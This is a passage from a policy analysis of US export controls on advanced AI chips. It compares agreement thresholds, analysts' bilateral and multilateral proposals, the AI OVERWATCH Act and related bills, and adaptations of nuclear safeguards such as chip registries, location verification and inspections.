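A low threshold would require many agreements, and the government has few people to negotiate them. The Institute for Progress (IFP) told the Commerce Department that American officials had spent a year in intensive talks with the UAE before the 2025 deals, and doubted that they could do the same with dozens of countries at once. A threshold near 200,000 GB300s would limit the requirement to a few very large projects, but a country could then acquire a great deal of computing power without an agreement.

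The effect of a limit also depends on whose chips count toward it. The Diffusion Rule set its allowance by country. This suits an agreement between governments, but the first few buyers can use up the allowance and leave nothing for a later one with a better security record. The March draft counted one company's chips in one country, so several companies can each stay just below the threshold, and a single company can stay below it by spreading its chips across countries. TrendForce mentions a plan by the British company Nscale to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 chips at four sites in the United States and Europe. Together, the sites come close to the top step, but no single foreign country would necessarily host enough chips to reach it.

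Buyers can also get around a limit by splitting their purchases among several organisations. For purchases below its licence-free limit, the Diffusion Rule added together everything that went to the same ultimate parent company, from every exporter, so a group could not multiply its limit by ordering through subsidiaries. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, warned that someone could still set up several shell organisations to collect large numbers of chips. They suggested cutting the limit from about 1,700 H100s to about 300, which would make this slower and easier to notice.

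A threshold fixed in computing power covers fewer chips each year because newer chips are more powerful. CSIS expected the Diffusion Rule's allowance of 50,000 H100s to equal about 6,400 typical chips in 2027. A fixed threshold makes sense if the danger comes from an absolute amount of computing power, such as the amount needed to train a model with a particular military use. If the aim is to keep other countries behind the leading American companies, the threshold should rise as those companies expand. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed doubling their limit of 300 H100s every year for three years. BIS and three other departments planned to review the Diffusion Rule's allowances annually. A statutory threshold would need a similar mechanism, or Congress would have to keep amending it.

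### Analysts' proposals for bilateral terms

Chavez, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, comes closest to a general system of bilateral agreements. He would have the US government publish criteria for access to advanced chips, based on four considerations:

- how closely the country's interests align with those of the United States;
- what the buyer intends to do with the chips;
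- whether the country's institutions can enforce safeguards;
- how large the deployment is.

Agreements between governments would then establish when and how the United States authorises AI projects in each country. They could limit where chips go and how much computing power a country receives. Chavez wants a standard text with room for country-specific provisions, so that diplomats would not have to start each negotiation afresh. Close allies would have access by default if they accepted basic safeguards, such as excluding Chinese hardware. In countries with weaker institutions, the United States would do more of the checking itself and refuse access if it could not reduce the main risks.

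Chavez also proposes two layers below the agreements between governments. Data center operators would need BIS authorisation, which he suggests making compulsory for large or risky projects. Contracts between companies would cover daily operations. His model for these is the 2024 "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which, despite its name, is a contract between Microsoft and G42. It provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London, and a joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter. Those remedies are more definite than anything publicly known about the Gulf governments' own promises.

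Chavez's system resembles section 123 in its standard terms and in placing an agreement above individual licences. However, the executive branch would write and could revise the criteria, and Chavez strongly emphasizes speed because Chinese suppliers will not wait for American procedures.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, disagree with him about fixed criteria. They favour sorting countries into groups similar to those in the Diffusion Rule, with agreements that could raise a country's allowance or move it into the most favoured group. They think the US government should say openly that countries can move up, but need not specify which reforms would qualify them, because leaving this vague preserves its bargaining power. They also oppose relying on separate deals with every country, which they think would leave officials with dozens of negotiations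 and thousands of licensing decisions.

If fixed criteria required every agreement to contain the same terms, there would be less to negotiate, but American officials would have less to bargain with. A government that met the criteria would also have a strong case for receiving chips, whatever else American officials wanted from it at the time.

Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, goes further towards tailored deals. It recommends "bespoke" partnerships with Brazil and India, closer work with Britain and Australia through their existing defence pact with the United States, and continued data center projects in the Gulf. The Gulf projects would include safeguards to stop the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in computing power. No nuclear criterion sets a comparable limit on a customer's total capacity.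 The report does not make licences depend on a signed agreement.

IFP recommends a narrower step. The Commerce Department would specify baseline security measures for any package in the AI Exports Program that gives a foreign country direct access to substantial amounts of advanced computing power. The measures could include customer checks, cybersecurity requirements and precautions against smuggling. They would apply to the goods and services American companies sell, and the host government would not necessarily promise anything.

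Hussain's report for the New Lines Institute covers only the UAE and focuses on what should happen after the first shipments. He proposes that the volume of future exports should depend partly on how often, and when, American officials suspect that chips have been diverted to China. The UAE would report on the status of the chips in each shipment, and trackers would confirm their location. His proposal partly resembles the nuclear cut-off, in which certain acts by the customer stop further trade. But he does not say how many diversions would trigger a reduction, and relying on suspected diversions could lead to constant disputes about the evidence.

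The Lawfare article focuses less on chip security than on what else the United States might obtain. It would make continued access to chips depend on Gulf governments limiting their investments in Chinese AI and chip companies and replacing Chinese cloud services in some government systems. It also recommends that Gulf funding for AI infrastructure in the United States equal American investment in the Gulf, which defines "matching" more clearly than the March draft did. These conditions are hard to put in a statute for all countries because few governments have the Gulf's money, and many have no significant investments in Chinese AI to give up.

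### Multilateral versions

Some authors draw on the international nuclear system rather than American export law. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes a group of countries, led by the United States and its democratic allies, whose members would commit to regulating the most advanced AI systems at home, sharing the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and preventing non-members from undermining those rules. Export controls on chips would support the third commitment, and a member that broke the rules could lose its membership and its access to advanced hardware.

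O'Keefe proposes offering countries something in return for the restrictions, such as subsidised access to AI models or dedicated computing capacity. He notes that a country could accept the shared chips and then leave the agreement, so the benefits would have to remain safe even if a recipient broke its promises. He concedes that the nuclear analogy is imperfect, since chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium.

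*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified how they regulate advanced AI. The system would start with a registry that gives each chip a unique identity, followed by random audits and then security features on the chips themselves. In the final stage, access to chips would depend on the agency's safeguards.

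This proposal would require a country to regulate advanced AI development throughout its territory, not just look after imported chips. Full-scope nuclear safeguards are similarly broad, applying to material from every supplier. The proposal would also need an international agency that does not yet exist, whereas the United States could negotiate bilateral agreements on its own authority.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an even stricter treaty, whose members would embargo AI chip sales to countries outside it. Members could trade chips with one another under a presumption of approval, and a technical body would track each transfer. The draft cites as a precedent the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export rules. Because the treaty aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence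 too early, it would also allow limits on how many AI chips the world makes.

### How the proposals compare

The table compares the proposals on the five features of a full agreement requirement, with section 123 in the first row. A dash means the feature is not one of the proposal's main recommendations. If the United States joined one of the multilateral arrangements by treaty, two thirds of the Senate would have to consent, but none of the three proposals is designed around a role for Congress.

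| Proposal | Binding force | Fixed criteria | Congressional review | Publication | Size threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 123 | Binding; no significant export without an agreement | Nine, in statute | Yes | Text public, one annex classified | None; depends on the type of export |
| Diffusion Rule (never applied) | Optional; an arrangement doubled the allowance | General subjects only | — | List of countries, not their promises | 790 million TPP per country |
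| March 2026 draft (withdrawn) | Assurances required above 1,000 chips; legal form unknown | Types of commitment; no investment ratio | None reported | None reported | 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips |
| Chavez | Agreement governs access; legal form open | Four public criteria and a standard text, not in statute | — | Criteria public | Limits in each agreement; no figure |
| Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy | Optional; a deal improves access | Deliberately left open | — | — | About 300 H100s per company a year without a licence, rising |
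| Egan | Partnerships, not a condition for licences | Tailored to each country | — | — | — |
| IFP | Terms attach to export packages, not governments | Baseline set by the Commerce Department | — | Baseline outlined in advance | "Substantial" computing power; no figure |
| Hussain | Future shipments depend on the UAE's record | Frequency and timing of diversions; no figures | Oversight, but no vote | — | — |
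| Lawfare | Conditions on continued Gulf access | Limits on Chinese ties; reciprocal investment | — | — | — |
| O'Keefe | Members that break the rules can lose access | Three commitments; detailed standards to follow | — | — | — |
| Belfield | No advanced chip imports without certification | Set by an international agency | — | — | Depends on the type of chip, not the quantity |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Embargo on AI chip sales to non-members | In the treaty text | — | Draft text public | — |

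## Bills that would give Congress a say over chip licences

Several bills would give Congress a vote on individual chip export licences, without requiring anything of the importing country's government. The most developed is the AI OVERWATCH Act, which congressional leaders had reportedly agreed by early December 2026 to put in the annual defence bill. None of the analysts' proposals is built around a vote in Congress.

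### Reviewing a sale or reviewing a country

Congress reviews foreign arms sales one at a time. Under a system dating from 1976, the executive branch must notify Congress 30 days before it approves a major sale. The notice period is 15 days for sales to NATO members and some other allies. Congress can stop a sale by passing a joint resolution of disapproval. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) traces the AI OVERWATCH Act's review directly to this process.

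Nuclear trade works the other way round: Congress reviews the agreement with the country, and individual exports then need only a licence.

Congress reviews arms sales one at a time, from a notice that identifies the buyer and the goods. A Section 123 nuclear agreement sets out a government's commitments on everything it will receive, including goods that nobody has ordered yet. Members reviewing an arms sale can object to the buyer or the quantity, but they have no text in which the buyer's government accepts inspections or gives up the right to pass the goods on. They do get another chance with the next sale, whereas Congress has little left to review once it has let a nuclear agreement through. In both systems the president can veto a resolution of disapproval, and no resolution has ever blocked an arms sale.

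### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would do

Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the House bill after President Trump decided to allow H200 sales to China. His committee approved an amended version on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), S. 4456, on 30 April with two Republican and three Democratic cosponsors.

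Both versions cover sales to "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and any other country under a US arms embargo that the secretary of state designates. The act would apply based on the buyer's nationality as well as its location, so it would cover sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

#### Covered and restricted chips

S. 4456 would create two classes of data-center chip. BIS could license "covered" chips after notifying Congress, but would have to refuse every application for "restricted" ones. The bill defines both classes mainly by total processing performance (TPP) and TPP per square millimetre of chip, which BIS already uses.

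| Test | Covered chip | Restricted chip |
|---|---|---|
| Performance alone | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP of 21,000 or more |
| Performance and density | TPP of 2,400 and density of 1.6, or TPP of 1,600 and density of 3.2 | TPP of 1,600 and density of 21 |
| Data transfer | Memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second, interconnect bandwidth of 1,100, or 1,700 combined | No separate test |
| First marketed after 1 January 2026 | Same tests | Any chip that meets the covered tests for performance or density |
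| Example | Nvidia H200 (TPP about 15,800) | Nvidia GB300 (TPP about 60,000) |

The GB300 figure is calculated from an estimate by the think tank CSIS that 13,200 GB300s would use up the Diffusion Rule's allowance of 790 million TPP. A chip is also covered if BIS already classifies it under 3A090 or 4A090, or if it closely resembles a chip classified that way.

Under the rule for new chips, a chip launched in 2027 with a TPP of 4,800 would be banned, even though it would have less than a third of the performance of an H200, which BIS could still license. The sponsors cite the H20, which Nvidia designed to fall just below an earlier US limit, as the reason for this rule. The bill would prevent a manufacturer from doing the same with a new chip just below a TPP of 21,000. Khawam notes that the bill's performance tests probably do not cover the H20 itself, but that the data-transfer test may.

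BIS could not adjust the thresholds for at least two years after the administration sent Congress a national AI strategy, which the bill also requires. Even then, an interagency committee would have to approve the change by majority vote, and the Commerce Department would have to consult Congress 30 days in advance.

#### The notice to Congress

At least 30 days before approving a licence for covered chips, BIS would have to send the application and the proposed licence to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. The notice period would double to 60 days for submissions between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress is usually in recess. No minimum quantity would apply, so a licence for one H200 would need the same notice as a licence for 100,000.

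The file must identify the quantity, the end user and all the licence conditions. BIS must also certify four things, with the analysis behind each:

- the licence has enforceable means of ensuring that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support a country of concern's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities;
- the sale will not harm the US defence industry or reduce the supply of chips for American buyers;
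- it will not erode the US lead over the buyer's country in total installed computing power;
- it will not harm US national security.

These certifications could stop more sales than a vote would. The first requires that the government have no information that the buyer supports such capabilities, even indirectly. Tencent and Alibaba, two of the largest approved H200 buyers, are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies. BIS would struggle to certify either unless it treated the listing as irrelevant to what the company does with its chips. The certification on installed computing power would also be hard to make, because every chip sent to China adds to China's total. Officials would have to argue that a sale was too small to matter, or that it strengthened the American lead in some other way.

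S. 4456 would mainly change when the committees see a licence file. They can already demand one, and the House committee published the China records in November 2026, months after BIS had granted the licences. Under the bill, the committees would receive the file before approval without having to ask. The bill does not require the committees or BIS to publish anything.

#### Cancelled licences and a freeze

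S. 4456 would terminate every existing licence for covered chips to countries of concern on the day it became law. The approvals for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips that the House committee disclosed would lapse, except for chips already delivered.

BIS would then have to refuse all new applications, within one business day of receiving each, until 14 days after the Commerce Department submitted the AI strategy. The strategy must include estimates of how many AI chips China can make itself and whether access to American chips would lead it to make fewer. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration could shorten the freeze by submitting it quickly or extend the freeze indefinitely by delaying.

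#### The exemption for trusted American companies

The bill would loosen controls in one respect, by letting a "trusted United States person", in practice probably a large cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon, send covered chips to most of the world without a licence. The company or its subsidiary would have to keep ownership and control of the chips, and could not send them to Macau, Hong Kong or any country under a US arms embargo.

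BIS would write the qualifying standards within 90 days, after asking for public comment. S. 4456 requires the standards to include physical security and cybersecurity, customer checks, annual audits or attestations, and a preference for chips from factories that support American manufacturing. Owners from countries of concern could hold no more than 10 percent of a qualifying company. The company also could not install most of its computing power abroad, but this limit is loose for the biggest operators. An operator with a million chips in the United States could put almost another million of the same kind overseas.

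Within the Gulf, the exemption would matter most in Saudi Arabia. BIS has already exempted Microsoft, Amazon and six other American companies from the licence requirement in the UAE, but exports to Saudi Arabia still need licences. Governments give assurances to support licences, so Washington would lose its usual occasion to request assurances when a trusted company built a data center there. A government could then get American-owned capacity without promising anything.

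G42 would probably not qualify even if it became an American company, as BIS's July 2026 rule envisages, because most of its planned computing power is in Abu Dhabi. Its Emirati owners would not breach the 10 percent limit, which applies only to countries of concern.

S. 4456 would also require BIS to consider extending the exemption to "certain allied countries". The bill defines an allied country by BIS's country groups as they stood on 1 January 2026. The UAE did not join the favoured group until July, so it would not count as an ally.

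### Whether Congress could block a licence

The two versions of the bill differ on its best-known provision, Congress's power to block exports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* describes a 30-day review in which Congress "may block the export through a joint resolution of disapproval". FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, describes the same process, as does Khawam for the version the committee approved in January.

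S. 4456 would require BIS to notify the committees, certify the sale and wait before it may issue the licence. Congress could pass a law against a particular sale, as it can at any time, but the bill contains no disapproval procedure to make that easier.

In the Senate, the arms-sale law lets a single senator force a vote on whether to take up a disapproval resolution, even if the majority leader doesn't want one. Without such a rule, the leadership can let 30 days pass without scheduling a vote, and an ordinary measure can need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The Senate text has no such rule, so opponents of a sale would have to rely on the certifications, publicity and whatever pressure committee members could put on BIS in that time.

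### Sales to partner countries

Neither version would let Congress review the Gulf sales. Under S. 4456, BIS would have to notify Congress before a Chinese university received one H200, but not before Humain received the 600,000 Nvidia chips it hopes to buy. The 500,000 chips a year discussed for the UAE would not trigger a notice either, unless some were going to a company with its headquarters or parent in a country of concern.

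The AI OVERWATCH Act uses the procedure for arms sales but applies it to different buyers. Most arms sale notifications concern friendly countries, because the United States does not sell weapons to its adversaries, and the wait is shorter for the closest allies. Section 123 agreements are likewise with countries that the United States is willing to supply. The Act would instead have Congress examine sales to rivals, many of which the bill would forbid anyway, and leave BIS to decide on the largest sales to partners.

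This makes sense if the only danger is that China gets the chips directly. It makes less sense if the danger is diversion, because smugglers usually buy through third countries, or if a partner could itself acquire a very large share of the world's computing power. The bill measures installed computing power only against countries of concern, so a partner could overtake all of them without any certification to Congress.

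Even if the notice requirement covered partner countries, Congress would still have no licence to review for G42, which no longer needs one for its chips. A bill aimed at such sales would also have to cover BIS's decisions to exempt a country or company from licensing. The nuclear model avoids this problem because it requires an agreement before any significant trade, however that trade is authorised.

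No bill or amendment appears to require congressional review of large chip sales to partners. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Restoring Export and Security Trade Restrictions for Integrated Circuit Technologies Act* (2025), a Democratic bill known as the RESTRICT Act, covers chips in other countries, but it is meant to restrict countries of concern while easing transfers to approved American companies abroad, much like the trusted-person exemption.

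### What the other chip bills would add

The other main bills also concentrate on China, though some would affect partner countries indirectly.

- **The GAIN AI Act** would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China and other countries of concern. It passed the Senate in 2025 as part of that year's defence bill. Negotiators dropped it from the final text after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Khawam.
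- **The SAFE Chips Act**, which Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons introduced in December 2025, would make the Commerce Department refuse licences for 30 months for chips more powerful than China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could then obtain. After that, the department would have to brief Congress a month before loosening the rules.
- **The Chip Security Act** would require companies to track the location of advanced AI chips to prevent smuggling.
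- **The Remote Access Security Act** would give the Commerce Department the means to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in data centers abroad.

Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) lists the last two among four bills that lawmakers were promoting in November. The others were the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment for China.

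The Chip Security Act would do the most to monitor chips in partner countries, since its location tracking would apply in places such as Abu Dhabi and Kuala Lumpur. But the duty would fall on companies, and host governments would not have to admit inspectors or investigate missing shipments. The MATCH Act demands that foreign governments tighten controls on their own equipment exports, but it sets no terms for the AI chips they import.

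BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access already does part of what the Remote Access Security Act is meant to do, but it does so by controlling the chips. A statute could give BIS direct authority over the remote rental of chips, and a later administration could not withdraw that authority by regulation.

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so it is an attractive place to attach measures that might stall on their own. In late June, Mast submitted a draft amendment containing the AI OVERWATCH text to the House (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In July, Banks secured the AI OVERWATCH Act's inclusion in the Senate defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The full House had passed its own defence bill by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026)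 compared it with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version.

The politics then shifted in the bills' favour. Reuters reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson saw "a developing consensus" for limiting chip exports to China and supported doing so himself.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg, identifies three measures: the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts. Scott's approval was reportedly the last the negotiators needed.

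The version of the AI OVERWATCH Act in that deal differs from the earlier ones, as the table shows. The source for the last column is Faisal.

| Provision | House committee version, January 2026 | S. 4456, April 2026 | Deal reported in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most powerful chips | BIS must refuse licences; it cannot relax the thresholds until two years after the AI strategy | Same | Ban on Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months |
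| Other advanced chips | 30 days' notice; Congress may pass a joint resolution of disapproval | 30 days' notice; no disapproval procedure | 30-day window for Congress to block licences |
| Existing licences | Terminated | Terminated | Not reported |
| Trusted American companies | Exempt from some licence requirements | Same | Not reported |
| Remote access | No separate control | No separate control | Measure against Chinese use of chips in foreign data centers |

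Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the GB300. An 18-month ban could be a concession to Nvidia, because the earlier versions set no end date and would not have let BIS relax the thresholds until two years after the administration submitted its AI strategy. The reported window to block licences is weak evidence that the negotiators preferred the House approach to the Senate's, because journalists also describe a simple notice period as a chance to block a sale. Only the statutory wording can show whether members could force a vote.

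The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December, five days after Scott's endorsement. The accounts of the chip deal predate this text, so the deal's terms may have changed in the final drafting. The text combines the Pentagon's legislation with acts on the State Department, intelligence, water projects and forests, and ends with a division for "Other Matters".

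### The objections and the sponsors' replies

The White House objected most strongly to the loss of presidential control. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote "Correct" when he shared a social media post calling the AI OVERWATCH Act an attack on the president's authority. Opponents argue that the constitution gives the president control over foreign affairs and that Congress should not supervise individual export decisions.

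Khawam finds this unpersuasive, for good reasons. The constitution gives Congress the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations", and the president controls exports only because Congress delegated that power by statute. Congress took some of it back in the defence act for fiscal 1999, which reclassified commercial satellites as defence articles and moved their licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department, after concerns about technology reaching China. A joint resolution of disapproval goes to the president for signature like any other bill, which makes it legally safer than the older "legislative veto" that the Supreme Court struck down in 1983.

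The stronger criticism is that the bill is rigid. The arms-export law bans weapons sales to state sponsors of terrorism but lets the president waive the ban for essential national security reasons. Section 123 also allows exemptions if Congress approves them. S. 4456 has no waiver for restricted chips. Until BIS could adjust the thresholds, a president who wanted to trade a limited sale for a Chinese concession would need a new law. The sponsors see this as an advantage because they object to the administration's use of chip controls in trade bargaining.

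Sacks also disputed the policy behind the bill. He argued that it is better to have Chinese AI companies depend on American chips than to give Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a protected market, because American companies would earn the revenue and Washington would keep some leverage. The sponsors reply that the buyers are too close to the Chinese military. Mast wrote that Nvidia was fighting to sell millions of chips to "Chinese military companies like Alibaba and Tencent". FDD Action added that American companies should not have to wait behind Chinese customers while advanced chips are scarce.

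Conservative influencers made a weaker case against the bill in a burst of posts shortly before the committee vote. Several claimed that it would let Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, "greenlight" chip sales to China. Congress could try to block a sale under the bill but could not approve one, and a disapproval would need majorities in both chambers. Khawam cites reporting that linked several of the accounts to a public relations firm, but nobody has established who paid for the campaign, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection.

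Nvidia had commercial reasons to oppose the bill, and Huang opposed it publicly. Notification would delay sales and make them less predictable, and the ban on new chips would close a market worth tens of billions of dollars. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies were still lobbying the administration in September 2026 to remove or soften the defence bill's chip provisions. Some AI developers took the other side, including Anthropic, whose chief executive compared chip sales to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. These developers also have a commercial interest, because they compete with Chinese AI companies.

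By December Nvidia had less to lose in the short term. It had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although Faisal reports that it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the previous quarter. It had also announced that newer cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software that can track Nvidia's processors for US government audits, which is close to what the Chip Security Act would require.

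At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). In an interview that evening, Banks accused Huang of dismissing warnings about national security (PBS News, *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'*, 2026). Smuggling is a better argument for the Chip Security Act than for congressional review, because smugglers do not apply for the licences that Congress would examine.

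## Nuclear criteria that can be adapted to compute

Unlike the bills before Congress, an AI chip agreement would place obligations on the importing government, so its drafters would need a list of them. Five of the nine nuclear criteria have plausible counterparts for chips, though some fit much better than others.

No published proposal appears to adapt each criterion to chips. The pairings in the table and the draft clauses below are therefore original analysis, though much of their content comes from existing rules and analysts.

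| Nuclear criterion | Counterpart for chips | Origin of the chip rule |
|---|---|---|
| No retransfer without US consent | No relocation, resale or significant remote rental without US consent | BIS's re-export and remote-access rules; IFP |
| Physical security | Security of buildings, networks and staff | IFP |
| Approved storage of weapons-usable material | Approved storage of model weights | Original; BIS has restricted transfers of weights |
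| Consent to enrichment or reprocessing | Consent to very large training runs | Original |
| No military use | No military use | BIS's conditions for H200 sales to China |

### Consent to retransfer

A country that buys American reactor fuel may not pass it on without US consent. Kerr and Nikitin note that the restriction also covers nuclear material the buyer produces using the export, such as plutonium from spent fuel.

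This criterion carries over to chips better than the others because US law already controls re-exports and transfers within a country. A retransfer clause would add a duty on the host government to help enforce those controls:

> The importing country shall prevent anyone from moving covered chips to another site, or transferring them to another party, without prior US consent.

IFP has recommended similar terms for companies in the American AI Exports Program. Their hardware would have to stay at an approved location, and they would have to tell BIS promptly about changes of ownership or signs of diversion. For smuggling hotspots, IFP suggested that the US government also consider requiring foreign partners to take their own enforcement measures.

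#### Checking where the chips are

Inspectors need to know where each chip is supposed to be. A registry would list every chip's serial number, owner and approved site, and owners would update it after each authorised sale or move. A chip found anywhere other than its approved site would be evidence of a breach.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's CSET, recommends making one body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however often the chip changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

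A registry needs no new technology, and BIS already collects some of the data. Its licence exception for American companies in Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries requires monthly reports, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). Registering older chips would take more work. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) cites an estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million chips of the H100 and H200 generation by the end of 2025. Someone would also have to check the registry against the hardware, because it contains only what owners declare.

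Location verification does this remotely. In the "ping-based" version, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key in its hardware and returns it, and the server times the reply. The time limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 6 milliseconds after the request must come from within 600 kilometres. A smuggler can delay a reply but not speed it up, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot pass as one near a server in Abu Dhabi.

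In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) report that early versions of location verification place a chip to within a few hundred miles. That is enough to distinguish the UAE from China but may not be enough to distinguish northern Vietnam from southern China. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) identify the secret key as the main weakness, because someone who extracted it could have another device in Abu Dhabi respond in place of a chip in China.

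The industry disputes whether tracking technology is ready. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately described the measures as feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Nvidia's products are better evidence than either statement. Tang and Tran write that the company has developed software that can show which country a chip is in, though apparently only for its Blackwell generation.

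CSET concludes that the cost of location verification would be manageable but "non-trivial". Verification would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but it has serious shortcomings that CSET thinks policymakers have neglected. CSET suggests letting companies test different methods before BIS requires any of them.

A chip that stops responding may have been smuggled or may be waiting for repair, and only a visit can determine which. Scher and Thiergart consider on-site inspection the only method that governments could use immediately, if inspectors can get into the data centers. Inspectors would count the chips, compare serial numbers with the registry and perhaps install cameras.

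They would not have to check every chip. If 5 percent of a site's chips were missing, each randomly chosen entry in the registry would have a 95 percent chance of matching a chip that was still there. The chance that 60 such entries all matched would be:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05

Sixty checks would therefore expose the shortfall about 95 percent of the time, even at a site with 35,000 chips. Detecting a 1 percent shortfall with the same confidence would take about 300 checks. These figures assume that inspectors choose which chips to check and can read each chip's identity electronically. Electronic reading is needed because a smuggler could put a false label on a cheaper chip.

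BIS cannot send inspectors into a foreign data center without permission. An agreement would help because the host government could promise access in advance instead of deciding on each request after a suspicion arises.

#### Remote access

Suppose a Chinese AI company rents 5,000 GB300s in a Malaysian data center. No chip has moved or changed owner, so the registry is correct, the chips respond on time, and inspectors find all of them in their racks. Every check under the retransfer clause passes, yet the company is using chips that the United States would not sell it. Nuclear negotiators never had to cover this case because uranium can't be used remotely.

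Chinese companies do rent chips in this way. In August 2026, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3, US officials were examining how these companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that by November some of the companies were trying to secure more capacity before Washington tightened the rules.

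BIS's remote-access rule closed much of this gap later that month. The 5,000 GB300s in the example, at about 300 million TPP, are 25 times its limit of 12 million. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together "linked" data centers that share work as one system, and that the control applies even to an owner who had no part in the original export. An agreement could use the same test by extending the retransfer clause:

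> ... or supplying significant computing power from them to a company from a country of concern ...

To check compliance with this part of the clause, the data center operator has to establish who is renting the chips, trace each customer's ownership to its ultimate parent, and compare the names with US restricted-party lists. It has to repeat these checks as owners change. BIS expects data centers and exporters to look for both direct and indirect Chinese ownership.

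Many cloud companies already know a good deal about their customers. Tang and Tran point out that cloud companies measure usage for billing and can cut off access immediately, which a chip seller cannot do after a sale. But customers can hide behind intermediaries. CNAS describes how Huawei probably used another Chinese company, Sophgo, to obtain nearly three million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. That case involved manufacturing, but a front company could rent computing power in the same way.

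A customer could also divide its work among many operators. Ten unconnected data centers could each supply the equivalent of 750 H200s without reaching BIS's limit, for a total of 7,500. Each operator would know only about its own customers. A host government could find some of these arrangements by comparing customer lists across its territory and demanding ownership records that a private company cannot obtain, but it could not see rentals in other countries.

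Chip sellers have begun to impose their own rules. Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). After the BIS rule, some sellers went further and refused to supply companies that rented any capacity to Chinese customers, according to CNBC (cited in Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). A complete ban is simpler to enforce than a revenue threshold and stricter than the law. But sellers can drop the ban when the market or the politics change, and it places no duty on a host government.

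### Physical security

Under a Section 123 agreement, the customer must protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage. The agreement does not have to contain every detail. The United States also negotiates "subsequent arrangements" to implement it, which can cover physical protection, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Cooperation Agreement Details*. The same division would suit chips, because methods of attacking computer networks change much faster than a 30-year agreement:

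> The importing country shall ensure that every data center with covered chips meets the agreed standards of physical, network and staff security, and shall admit US inspectors to check.

IFP has outlined what such standards might contain. Companies would report incidents and submit plans for guarding the site, vetting staff and protecting the network. BIS could audit the companies at any time. For high-risk countries, IFP suggests considering the Pentagon's building standards and the security controls that US agencies use for their own computer systems, including FedRAMP High, a demanding federal standard for cloud services.

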